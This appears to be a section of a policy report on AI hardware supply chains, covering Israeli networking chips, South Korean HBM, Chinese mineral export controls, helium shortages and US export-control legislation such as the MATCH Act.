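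The shares below are rough industry estimates. The last column gives the time a fab would normally need to approve another company's machine for one manufacturing step, assuming that company already sells a suitable one.

| Type of machine | American leader | Leader's share | Main alternatives | Time to switch one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal deposition by sputtering | Applied Materials | About 80% | Ulvac (Japan), Naura (China) | 1 to 2 years |
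| Plasma etching | Lam Research | About 45% | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron (Japan), AMEC (China) | 6 to 18 months |
| Polishing | Applied Materials | About 65% | Ebara (Japan) | 6 to 12 months |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | Over 50% | Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec (Japan), Onto (US), Nova and Camtek (Israel) | 6 months to 2 years |

To switch machines, a fab installs the new one and adjusts its settings until the wafers match those from the old one. It then processes enough test wafers to show that yields haven't fallen. Some customers also want to approve the change. This is manageable for one step, but an advanced chip needs hundreds of deposition and etching steps, and small differences in one can cause problems in the next.

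No American toolmaker has a monopoly like ASML's, because each has at least one Japanese competitor that can do most of what it does. The United States and Japan can therefore back each other up to some extent, but their capacity is limited. Tokyo Electron has roughly a quarter of the etching market, so it would have to nearly triple its output to take over Lam's share. Fabs would also run short of spare parts before they ran short of machines, as they would if they lost ASML's support.

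### Israel's networking chips

Some of these American tools come partly from Israel. Applied Materials develops electron-beam measuring machines in Rehovot, and KLA bought the Israeli company Orbotech in 2019 for about $3.4 billion. Nvidia's networking business is much larger than either.

A model is too big to train on one accelerator, so developers divide the work among thousands. After each round of calculation, the accelerators have to combine their results before any of them can start the next. In the usual method, they pass the data around in a ring. With N accelerators and D gigabytes of results, each accelerator has to send

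2 × (N − 1) / N × D

which is close to 2D when N is large. Suppose D is 100 gigabytes, so each accelerator sends about 200. A connection of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second and needs 4 seconds. One that is twice as fast needs 2. If the calculation itself takes 10 seconds, a round takes 14 seconds on the slower network and 12 on the faster one. The faster network therefore gets 17% more work out of the same accelerators. In practice, programmers hide some of the delay by sending early results while the calculation continues, but a slow or faulty connection can still leave thousands of expensive chips waiting.

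Nvidia's networking revenue was about $8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. A year later it was about $21 billion, or 18% of the company's total. NEWSru.co.il's *Выручка Nvidia от сетевых решений, разработанных в Израиле, выросла за год* (2026) describes the networking products as developed mainly by Nvidia's Israeli unit, and the chips inside them come from foundries abroad. Globes' *Nvidia Israel Q3 revenue jumped to $21b* (2026) therefore overstates Israel's part by crediting the whole sum to Israel. On that count, Nvidia's local business would be the country's largest company by revenue.

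Nvidia's Israeli workforce has grown from fewer than 3,000 to about 6,000 in roughly five years, according to Amit Krig, who runs the business there and spoke to Globes (*Nvidia Israel head*, 2026). They work in five research centres, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia inaugurates expanded Beersheba R&D center*. In early December 2026, NEWSru.co.il reported that the company planned to double its Israeli workforce (*"Калькалист": Nvidia намерена удвоить свой штат в Израиле*).

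Customers can get networking equipment from companies other than Nvidia. Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell all make chips for Ethernet, the standard used in most data centres, while Google connects its TPUs with its own network. In 2024, Meta described two clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs each, one using Nvidia's InfiniBand network and the other using Ethernet switches from Arista and Meta. Meta tuned both until the network no longer held back large training jobs, and trained one of its main models on the Ethernet cluster. A data-centre owner would normally change networks when building a new cluster, since replacing the switches and cables in an old one would put it out of service.

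Inside a rack, the GPUs in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system communicate through Nvidia's own NVLink switches. No other company sells a compatible replacement, so customers who want to avoid these switches have to buy a different accelerator.

### Other Israeli chip businesses

Intel, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Marvell all design chips in Israel. Amazon's Annapurna Labs, which develops Trainium, began as an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015. Among the alternatives to Nvidia's networking products, Cisco's main family of switch chips grew out of the Israeli start-up Leaba, and one of Broadcom's grew out of another, Dune Networks. A buyer that left Nvidia because it was worried about a war in Israel could therefore still end up relying on engineers there.

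Intel also has a large fab at Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. It makes processors for PCs and servers on a process several generations behind the leading edge, so it can't replace TSMC for accelerators. In December 2023, the Israeli government agreed to contribute $3.2 billion to a $25 billion expansion. Intel stopped work on the expansion in June 2024.

Tower Semiconductor, Israel's own foundry company, had revenue of about $1.57 billion in 2025. It makes analog and radio chips and is a leading supplier of silicon photonics, which turn electrical signals into light for the optical cables between racks. Demand for these from AI data centres has grown quickly. But Tower also has plants in the United States, Japan and Italy, and customers could switch to GlobalFoundries, TSMC or STMicroelectronics. They would have to redesign their chips, which usually takes at least a year.

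Nova and Camtek make measuring and inspection tools. Nova's machines shine light on a repeating pattern and compare the reflection with a computer model to work out the width and depth of structures too small for an ordinary microscope. Camtek's machines inspect advanced packages and HBM, where a single badly shaped solder bump can ruin a stack. In 2025, Nova had revenue of about $880 million and Camtek had about $495 million. KLA and Onto compete with both, so a chipmaker could replace either company's tools in the time it takes to approve a new machine.

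### What cybersecurity protects

A coalition of democracies could control every step of the supply chain and still lose much of its advantage to theft. It could also lose production to a computer virus, as TSMC did in 2018.

On 3 August 2018, TSMC staff connected a new machine to the factory network without first checking its software for viruses. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, a program that spreads by itself through a flaw in older versions of Windows, though no one had been trying to attack TSMC. The virus reached computers at plants in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, where it made machines crash or restart repeatedly. TSMC had about 80% of the affected machines working again within two days and the rest soon afterwards. The incident cost the company about NT$2.6 billion ($85 million), roughly as much as the 2024 earthquake.

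Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw more than a year earlier. Fabs are slow to install such updates because engineers must first test that any change to a machine's computer won't affect the wafers. Many machines run the same software for a decade or more. Fabs therefore scan new equipment for viruses and divide the factory network into sections so that an infection in one can't spread to the rest. TSMC later helped write SEMI E187, an industry standard for the security of new chipmaking machines.

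Chip designs are easier to steal than machines, and companies have to protect them from insiders as well as outsiders. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He had legitimate access to the files, so Google needed ways to spot unusual copying by its own staff. A stolen design is of limited use, because the thief still needs a foundry that can make the chip, and by then the owner may have a better design.

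Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are useful to a thief because anyone who has them and enough accelerators can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, and security staff have a much better chance of noticing it.

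In the data centre, attackers might target the systems that control power and cooling, since accelerators shut down within minutes if they overheat. Cloud companies also have to keep customers who share a building out of each other's data. Nvidia's data-processing units, which its Israeli engineers developed, help by running network security on a separate chip that a customer's programs can't reach.

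Israeli companies are strong in cybersecurity, partly because the army trains many young specialists in its intelligence units. Check Point, which sells firewalls, had revenue of about $2.7 billion in 2025. That year, Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which looks for weaknesses in cloud systems, and the American company Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay about $25 billion for CyberArk, which controls access to administrators' accounts. American companies such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft sell competing products. A large company might need a year to change its security software and would be more exposed to attack during the move, but it would have plenty of suppliers to choose from.

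### Is Israel a chokepoint?

Israel is close to being a chokepoint for Nvidia, but not for AI as a whole. If all of Nvidia's Israeli engineers stopped work tomorrow, foundries could keep making the networking chips those engineers had already designed, but the next generation would be late. Assembling and training a comparable team elsewhere might take two or three years, while Nvidia's customers expect new products every year. Nvidia would probably fall a year or two behind its plans, and some customers would move to Google's or AMD's systems. AI companies would have slower or more expensive equipment for a while.

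When war began in October 2023, Israel called up about 300,000 reservists, including many engineers. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia said that some of its Israeli employees had been absent for long periods but that the effect on its business hadn't been significant. Nvidia's networking sales then grew sharply, even though the fighting in Gaza continued into 2025 and Iranian missiles hit Israeli cities that June.

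These sales are weaker evidence than they look, because the products were often designed years earlier. A call-up that delays a chip in 2024 might not affect revenue until 2026 or later, and outsiders rarely learn which features a company dropped to meet its schedule. Emigration could do more lasting harm. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, counted about 8,300 technology workers who left Israel for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024, around 2% of the workforce. Nvidia's decision to keep hiring suggests it considers the risk acceptable.

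The cause of the halt at Kiryat Gat is also hard to determine. Israeli critics could reasonably blame the war, but Intel was losing money and later delayed or cancelled factories in Ohio, Germany and Poland. Either way, the delay had little effect on the supply of accelerators, because the plant wasn't going to make them.

Foreign ownership makes Israel's position less secure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and Globes immediately asked what a successor might do with the company's planned Israeli campus and its property there, worth hundreds of millions of shekels. The board reinstated Huang less than two weeks later, but the episode showed how much depends on decisions made in California. An American owner can move projects abroad, and in a long war it might have to. But foreign owners also give Israeli engineers access to customers and capital that a local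 company would struggle to find. Krig thinks Israel should build more companies like Mellanox, which developed and sold complete products, instead of relying on research centres that work on parts of other companies' products.

Israel's government would also struggle to use networking chips as leverage. It could try to stop Nvidia's engineers from sending their work abroad, but Nvidia's headquarters already has the existing designs, and technology accounts for more than half of Israel's exports. The country also needs Nvidia's hardware. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced plans for four companies to install more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030. By most accounts, that is many times the country's present capacity. TSMC will make the processors.

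## Supplies the five economies do not control

TSMC can't finish an Nvidia accelerator without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and South Korea makes most of it. The five economies also rely on Chinese refineries for gallium, rare earths and graphite, and Taiwan's chipmakers entered 2026 dependent on Qatar for most of their helium. South Korea is a democracy and an American ally, so the main problem with memory is limited spare capacity. But China has already restricted several of the minerals.

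### Memory from South Korea

To make a stack of HBM, a manufacturer bonds 12 thinned memory dies on top of a base die, which manages the traffic between the stack and the processor. Copper-filled holes connect the dies. One bad die or connection can ruin the stack. If each of the 12 dies goes on successfully 99% of the time, 89% of stacks work (0.99¹²), and if the rate drops to 98%, 78% do.

This trouble is worthwhile because it makes the memory fast. HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as the previous one (Sean, *HBM3E vs HBM4*, 2026). At 8 gigabits per second on each line, a stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second.

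Language models need that speed because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again. For a single user, the most tokens it can write per second is

memory bandwidth / size of the weights it reads

Suppose the weights take up 200 gigabytes. Eight HBM4 stacks provide 16 terabytes per second, enough for 80 tokens a second. The ordinary memory in a good server provides about 0.6 terabytes per second, enough for 3 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Data centres get more out of each read of the weights by serving many users at once, but with ordinary memory most of the processor would still sit idle. A few accelerators, such as Groq's, keep the weights on the processor itself, but each chip holds so little that a large model needs hundreds of them.

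SK Hynix has about 57% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Akimitsu's figure of 4,174 for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, implies that Samsung and Micron have a little over a fifth each. The two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, therefore supply nearly 80% of HBM. If both stopped supplying it, Micron would have to make almost five times as much as it does now to replace their output. SK Hynix in turn depends on Taiwan's TSMC for the base dies in its HBM4.

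SK Hynix began shipping 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in volume at the end of June, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). By October, customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could ship. *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. If current negotiations succeed, its output will be effectively sold out through 2029.

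The expected end of the shortage keeps getting later. In October 2025, SK Hynix thought it would last through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, it expected shortages until at least 2030, according to ServerNews' *SK Hynix* (2026). The company's accounts support the claim, although it has a reason to predict scarcity while it is negotiating prices. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating profit was 80% of its revenue.

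Demand forecasts deserve more suspicion. *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (박, 2026) cites an estimate by the South Korean broker Meritz that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and AMD want 95 to 100 billion gigabits of HBM in 2028. Market researchers had expected the whole market to be about 55 billion. In a shortage, buyers often ask for more than they need, and Broadcom develops Google's accelerators, so the two companies may be counting some of the same memory. But even without Google's 20 billion, the requests add up to at least 75 billion.

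Memory makers can convert ordinary production lines to HBM, but Meritz estimates that they give up three to four units of ordinary memory for each unit of HBM capacity, which leaves less memory for phones and PCs. New investment in August 2026 would not produce much before the second half of 2028. To get more HBM sooner, Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth it requires for Vera Rubin by 13% so that more of its suppliers' stacks would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies.

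### Why the minerals come from Chinese refineries

Power-supply chips and the lasers in optical cables often contain gallium. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into the magnets of the precise motors in fab machines. Yttrium, one of these metals, also protects the inside of etching machines from plasma. Graphite goes into backup batteries and the furnaces used to grow silicon crystals.

Akimitsu compares China's share of each mineral at different stages:

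| Mineral | Reserves in the ground | Mining | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Cobalt | 1.3% | Under 3% | 79% |
| Gallium | None reported | Not mined separately | 99% |

The refining figures for graphite, rare earths and cobalt are for 2024, and the rest are for 2025. Cobalt is the clearest evidence that geology doesn't explain these figures, because China has almost no cobalt but refines ore from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces very little of either.

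Rare earth refining is hard to establish, and countries can easily lose it. Rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of stages of acids and solvents, and processing the ore often leaves radioactive waste. China tolerated the pollution and supported its producers for decades, while higher costs and stricter rules drove out competitors elsewhere.

Gallium can be recovered at alumina refineries, so it needs no mine of its own. These refineries, which supply aluminium smelters, dissolve bauxite ore in hot caustic soda, and traces of gallium dissolve with it. A refinery can recover the metal by adding equipment. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each used to produce it but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. World output is only about 909 tonnes a year,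 and Chinese producers could cut their prices at any time, so a new producer would be taking a risk for a small market.

### China's restrictions since 2023

China informally stopped rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a collision at sea. Smuggling undermined China's control of the trade, and the government later merged more than 100 producers into six, according to *Chained to China*, a chapter of an annual report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. China also passed an export control law in 2020. The mergers and the law gave China the small number of companies and the legal powers that a government needs to use a chokepoint.

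In August 2023, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and some radio chips. The USCC describes this as retaliation for American chip controls. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month, and shipments then resumed slowly. In December, China also began requiring licences for graphite exports. That month it banned exports of the technology for extracting gallium, which made it harder for other countries to build their own plants.

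A year later, in December 2024, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The price of germanium outside China rose from little more than $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 by September 2025. But American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, probably because traders were rerouting Chinese metal around the ban.

The rare-earth controls did more immediate damage. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China required licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. Yttrium became more than forty times as expensive in Europe during 2025, while its price in China barely moved. Fabs could bear the higher cost because yttrium is such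 a cheap input, but their toolmakers still had to find a supply.

In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls. Foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to sell goods abroad that contained even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, and officials would review sales for advanced chips case by case. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed a truce, and China suspended for a year both the October rules and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

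Both suspensions now run for only two months at a time. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported the rare-earth extension on 9 November 2026. The ban on the other metals is suspended until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Analysts say this roughly matches the current trade truce (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Sales to the American military are still illegal (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

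The suspensions also leave the licensing rules of 2023 and April 2025 in force, so China can slow shipments without announcing a new ban. Applicants have to say who will use the material, and the USCC warns that their answers let Chinese officials map foreign supply chains and find more weak points. In Farrell and Newman's terms, China gets the panopticon effect (information about others) along with the chokepoint effect (the power to cut them off). A two-month extension gives an American company time to build up stocks, but is too short to build a refinery.

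### How Nexperia's cheap chips stopped car plants

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips, many of which sell for a few cents. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Nexperia processes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and has about 70% of its European-made chips packaged in China.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's owner, Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting their products. Later that month, Nexperia's Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to the company's main packaging plant, in Dongguan, which left the plant short of wafers and Europe with wafers it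 couldn't package.

Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Carmakers couldn't simply buy the parts elsewhere, because they had to test and approve any replacement. China began allowing civilian exports in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on the 19th.

Nexperia remains split. In November 2026, it sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech denies the allegations and says the court-appointed managers discriminate against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). The court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says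 the order has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The managers are now looking for investors to buy a stake. *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that they deny planning to divide the company, although Wingtech says they proposed it.

These stoppages hit the car industry, not AI. But an AI server needs thousands of similar parts for power and electrical protection, and one missing part can hold up a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Server makers do have other suppliers for most of these parts. Circuit boards may be a bigger weakness, since China makes about half of the world's supply. The USCC thinks losing China's supply would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. Taiwan and Japan also make advanced boards, but they would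 struggle to replace that much capacity quickly.

### Helium and neon

Fabs blow helium behind a wafer to carry away heat during etching and deposition, because it conducts heat well and is chemically inert. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40% to 50% of a fab's machines use helium, according to Cailian Press's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). Other gases are poor substitutes. A physicist told Marketplace, in *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), that neon might cost 10,000 times as much as helium.

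Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium until the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and struck Qatar's gas plants, which produce helium as a by-product. Taiwan was especially exposed. In 2025, it got nearly 88% of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar, up from 46% in 2021, as Hsiao found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026).

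Other producers then restricted helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April, according to St. John (*U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026), and China banned exports on 10 July (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026). Spot prices had tripled by October.

Even so, no fab is known to have shut. Chipmaking accounts for only 10% to 15% of helium demand (Krugel, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*, 2026). Without Qatar, the world would still have about 70% of its former supply, nearly five times what chipmakers use. Chipmakers can also outbid most other buyers. The United States, the largest producer, increased its exports by 70%, and by July it was the main source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

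Polar has received less helium from one of its three suppliers. SK Hynix said early in the war that it had enough stock and varied sources. Some Qatari production and shipping resumed in the second half of the year, but repairs could take three to five years. A second large loss during the repairs would be much harder to absorb, and the American government can't release a reserve because it finished selling its helium system in 2024.

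Chipmakers faced a similar problem with neon in 2022. The lasers in DUV lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon, and Ukraine purified about half of the world's chip-grade supply. After Russia invaded, Ukraine's two main producers, in Mariupol and Odesa, stopped work. Prices rose several-fold, but the big chipmakers kept producing by using stockpiles, recycled gas and other suppliers. They had begun to diversify after neon prices jumped in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. SK Hynix started buying neon from a South Korean steelworks, which can separate it from air. Much of the other replacement gas came from China, so some buyers still depended on a risky supplier.

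### How long the remedies take

Akimitsu gives the times for mines, and the time for memory plants follows from Meritz's forecast. The other times are rough estimates that assume a company already has money and permission to start.

| Remedy | Time before it helps | Most useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | At once, if bought in advance | Gallium, germanium, rare earths | Runs out in a long dispute |
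| Using less | Months to 2 years | Helium, rare earths | Some use is unavoidable |
| Recycling | 1 to 3 years | Helium, neon, factory scrap | Old products are hard to collect |
| Recovery at existing refineries | 1 to 3 years | Gallium | Cheap Chinese competition |
| New memory plant | About 2 years or more | HBM | Machines and trained staff |
| New refinery | 3 to 5 years | Rare earths, graphite | Cheap Chinese competition |
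| New mine | 4 to 5 years to build; over 10 from discovery | Rare earths, graphite | Still needs a refinery |

**Stockpiling** offers the best value for gallium. The United States uses about 20 tonnes of gallium a year. At $1,000 a kilogram, a three-year supply would cost $60 million, less than a quarter of the price of one EUV machine. Liquid helium is much harder to store because it boils off from its shipping containers within about six weeks, although producers can keep helium gas in underground caverns. HBM is expensive and soon goes out of date.

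**Substitutes** are often inadequate. Magnets without rare earths have about a tenth of the strength of the best ones, and gallium has no replacement in many of its uses. Manufacturers can make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, but China produces 91% to 94% of the battery-grade kind, a larger share than it has of mined graphite. Using less of a scarce material works better. The US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, certain magnets would contain about 43% less heavy rare earth material.

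**Recycling** works well inside factories, where the scrap is clean and easy to collect, but badly for old products. Recyclers recover less than 5% of the rare-earth magnets in discarded products.

Recovering gallium at existing refineries looks more promising. Akimitsu cites research that found bauxite and zinc plants could yield five times current world output. In October 2025, the United States, Japan and Australia backed a project at an Alcoa alumina refinery in Western Australia that would make 100 tonnes a year, about a tenth of world output but five times what the United States uses. The project could remove much of China's leverage over gallium even if China still dominated the market.

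New rare-earth refineries need customers who will keep paying when Chinese prices fall. In 2025, the US Defense Department guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, because private buyers would probably have returned to Chinese suppliers as soon as the dispute ended. Japan has tried the longest to do without Chinese supplies. After 2010, it spent $1.2 billion on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes, and fifteen years later it had cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from more than 90% to 60%.

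## Export controls and the disputes they cause among allies

Democracies restrict exports too, mostly to keep China from making advanced chips. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022, but it can't enforce them alone, because the lithography machines that advanced fabs need come from the Netherlands and Japan. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would make both countries match American controls or be subject to them. The Dutch government was trying to stop the bill.

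### How a licence becomes leverage

Governments usually start by requiring a licence to export certain products. They define these products by technical characteristics, such as how precisely a lithography machine lines up two layers. Officials may judge each application on its merits, start from a presumption of denial that the applicant can try to overcome, or refuse them all. Governments can also restrict sales to particular customers. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that suppliers can't ship certain goods to without a licence, even if other buyers can import the same goods freely.

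Controls on parts and servicing affect machines customers already own, such as those ASML has delivered to Chinese fabs. In October 2022, the United States also barred its citizens and residents from helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The US government later exempted Americans who work for companies from allied countries.

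A government normally has authority only over its own territory and companies, but extraterritorial controls restrict what foreign companies may sell from abroad. The best known is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment.

The United States used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Any foundry that made chips for Huawei with American tools or software now needed an American licence. TSMC can't make chips without those tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had also sold its cheaper phone brand. In 2023, it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

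### A Dutch machine under the rule

Suppose ASML wants to ship an immersion DUV machine from Veldhoven to a Chinese fab that makes advanced processors. Whether it needs an American licence depends on four questions:

1. **How much of the machine is American?** Foreign goods bound for China normally come under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value. If the machine sells for $80 million and contains $12 million of such parts, the share is 15%, so it passes this test. But for some machines the United States has set the limit at zero, and then a single controlled part is enough.
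2. **Did American technology help to make it?** A machine with no American parts can still be the direct product of American software or technology. The widest versions of the rule also cover a machine that contains any chip made with American tools. Chipmakers use those tools for nearly every modern chip, and a lithography machine is full of chips.
3. **Who will use it?** The rule applies only to certain products, customers and uses. An advanced fab triggers it, while a plant that makes simple chips for washing machines may not.
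4. **Does the exporting country have its own controls?** In December 2024, the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its widest rules on chipmaking tools, because both restrict such exports themselves.

Because of this exemption, the Dutch government currently decides whether ASML can send the machine to China. Without the exemption, ASML would need permission from the US government. If it shipped the machine without that permission, the United States could fine it or cut it off from American parts, including the light sources that ASML develops in San Diego.

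The five economies don't all get the same treatment. Taiwan and Israel were not on the list of exempt countries, and neither was South Korea.

### The controls since 2022

| Date | Government | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, under US pressure |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced AI chips, and tools and American staff for advanced Chinese fabs |
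| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Covers more AI chips, and two older ASML immersion models if they are going to advanced fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Adds HBM and 24 more types of tools, and widens the foreign direct product rule |
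| November 2026 | United States | Restricts chips for data centres abroad that supply Chinese companies |

The gaps between these dates gave Chinese fabs time to stock up. The Netherlands acted eleven months after the United States and let ASML keep delivering some of the newer machines until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase, because ASML was also filling older Chinese orders while some other customers postponed theirs.

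Washington has also loosened some controls. It allows case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an accelerator one generation behind Blackwell, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). IO+ reports that Nvidia must hand over a quarter of the proceeds, which Dutch critics see as a sign that national security is not Washington's only motive.

The latest American rule also affects countries that are not adversaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau considers the risk of smuggling higher. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

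The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the United States never enforced. That rule would have limited how many accelerators most countries could import, including Israel but not Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands. The basic allowance was roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs per country through 2027, a quarter of what Nvidia now plans to help install in Israel by 2030.

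### What the MATCH Act would require

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets out three stages.

First, within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials would list the equipment and the Chinese fabs that the bill covers. The equipment would have to include every immersion DUV machine, however old or imprecise, and the tools that etch and fill the deep holes in HBM, as well as components.

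American diplomats would meanwhile ask the allies that make such equipment to adopt two kinds of control. One would stop sales and servicing of the listed equipment anywhere in China. The other would stop almost all supplies to the listed fabs, including items not on the equipment list, and end servicing there. Allies would have 150 days to comply, and the United States could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they were taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

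Finally, if an ally still had not complied, the United States would have to act itself. It could directly claim jurisdiction over the ally's machines, or forbid the use of essential American components in machines for China. It would also refuse all licences for servicing at the listed fabs.

The bill would settle all four questions in advance for the Dutch immersion machine. The machine would fall under US rules if it had any American content, or if it contained any chip, since the bill presumes that chipmakers use American technology. The ban would cover nearly every buyer in China, and the Dutch exemption would end. The main exception is for existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

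The bill treats every plant belonging to five Chinese chip companies as a listed fab, including plants that make only older chips. The companies are Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for an older plant and later moving them to an advanced one.

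The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60 days. It also replaces the flat refusal of licences with a presumption of denial. But it defines servicing very broadly, including remote troubleshooting, software updates, training and maintenance advice. Both versions would expire after five years.

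### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act's supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's draft included a stronger version than the House committee's, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it.

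The outcome still looked uncertain on 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

Congressional negotiators released their joint text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act, late that same day. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg and the South China Morning Post, says the text would press allies to stop servicing tools in Chinese fabs. The text also includes two other bills, one to block sales of Blackwell-class accelerators to China and one to combat chip smuggling. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December,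 and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days. As of that date, both chambers still had to vote on it.

### The case for closing the gap

The bill's sponsors argue that a control fails if an ally keeps selling what American companies can't, and they have good evidence that this has happened. The Netherlands kept EUV machines out of China, but Chinese fabs bought DUV machines instead and use them to make Huawei's AI chips. IO+ reports that the fabs now have more than 300 DUV machines. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain."

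The EUV ban also suggests that controls work when no other country sells a substitute. Seven years later, Chinese fabs still have no commercial supplier of EUV machines and have to rely on repeated patterning.

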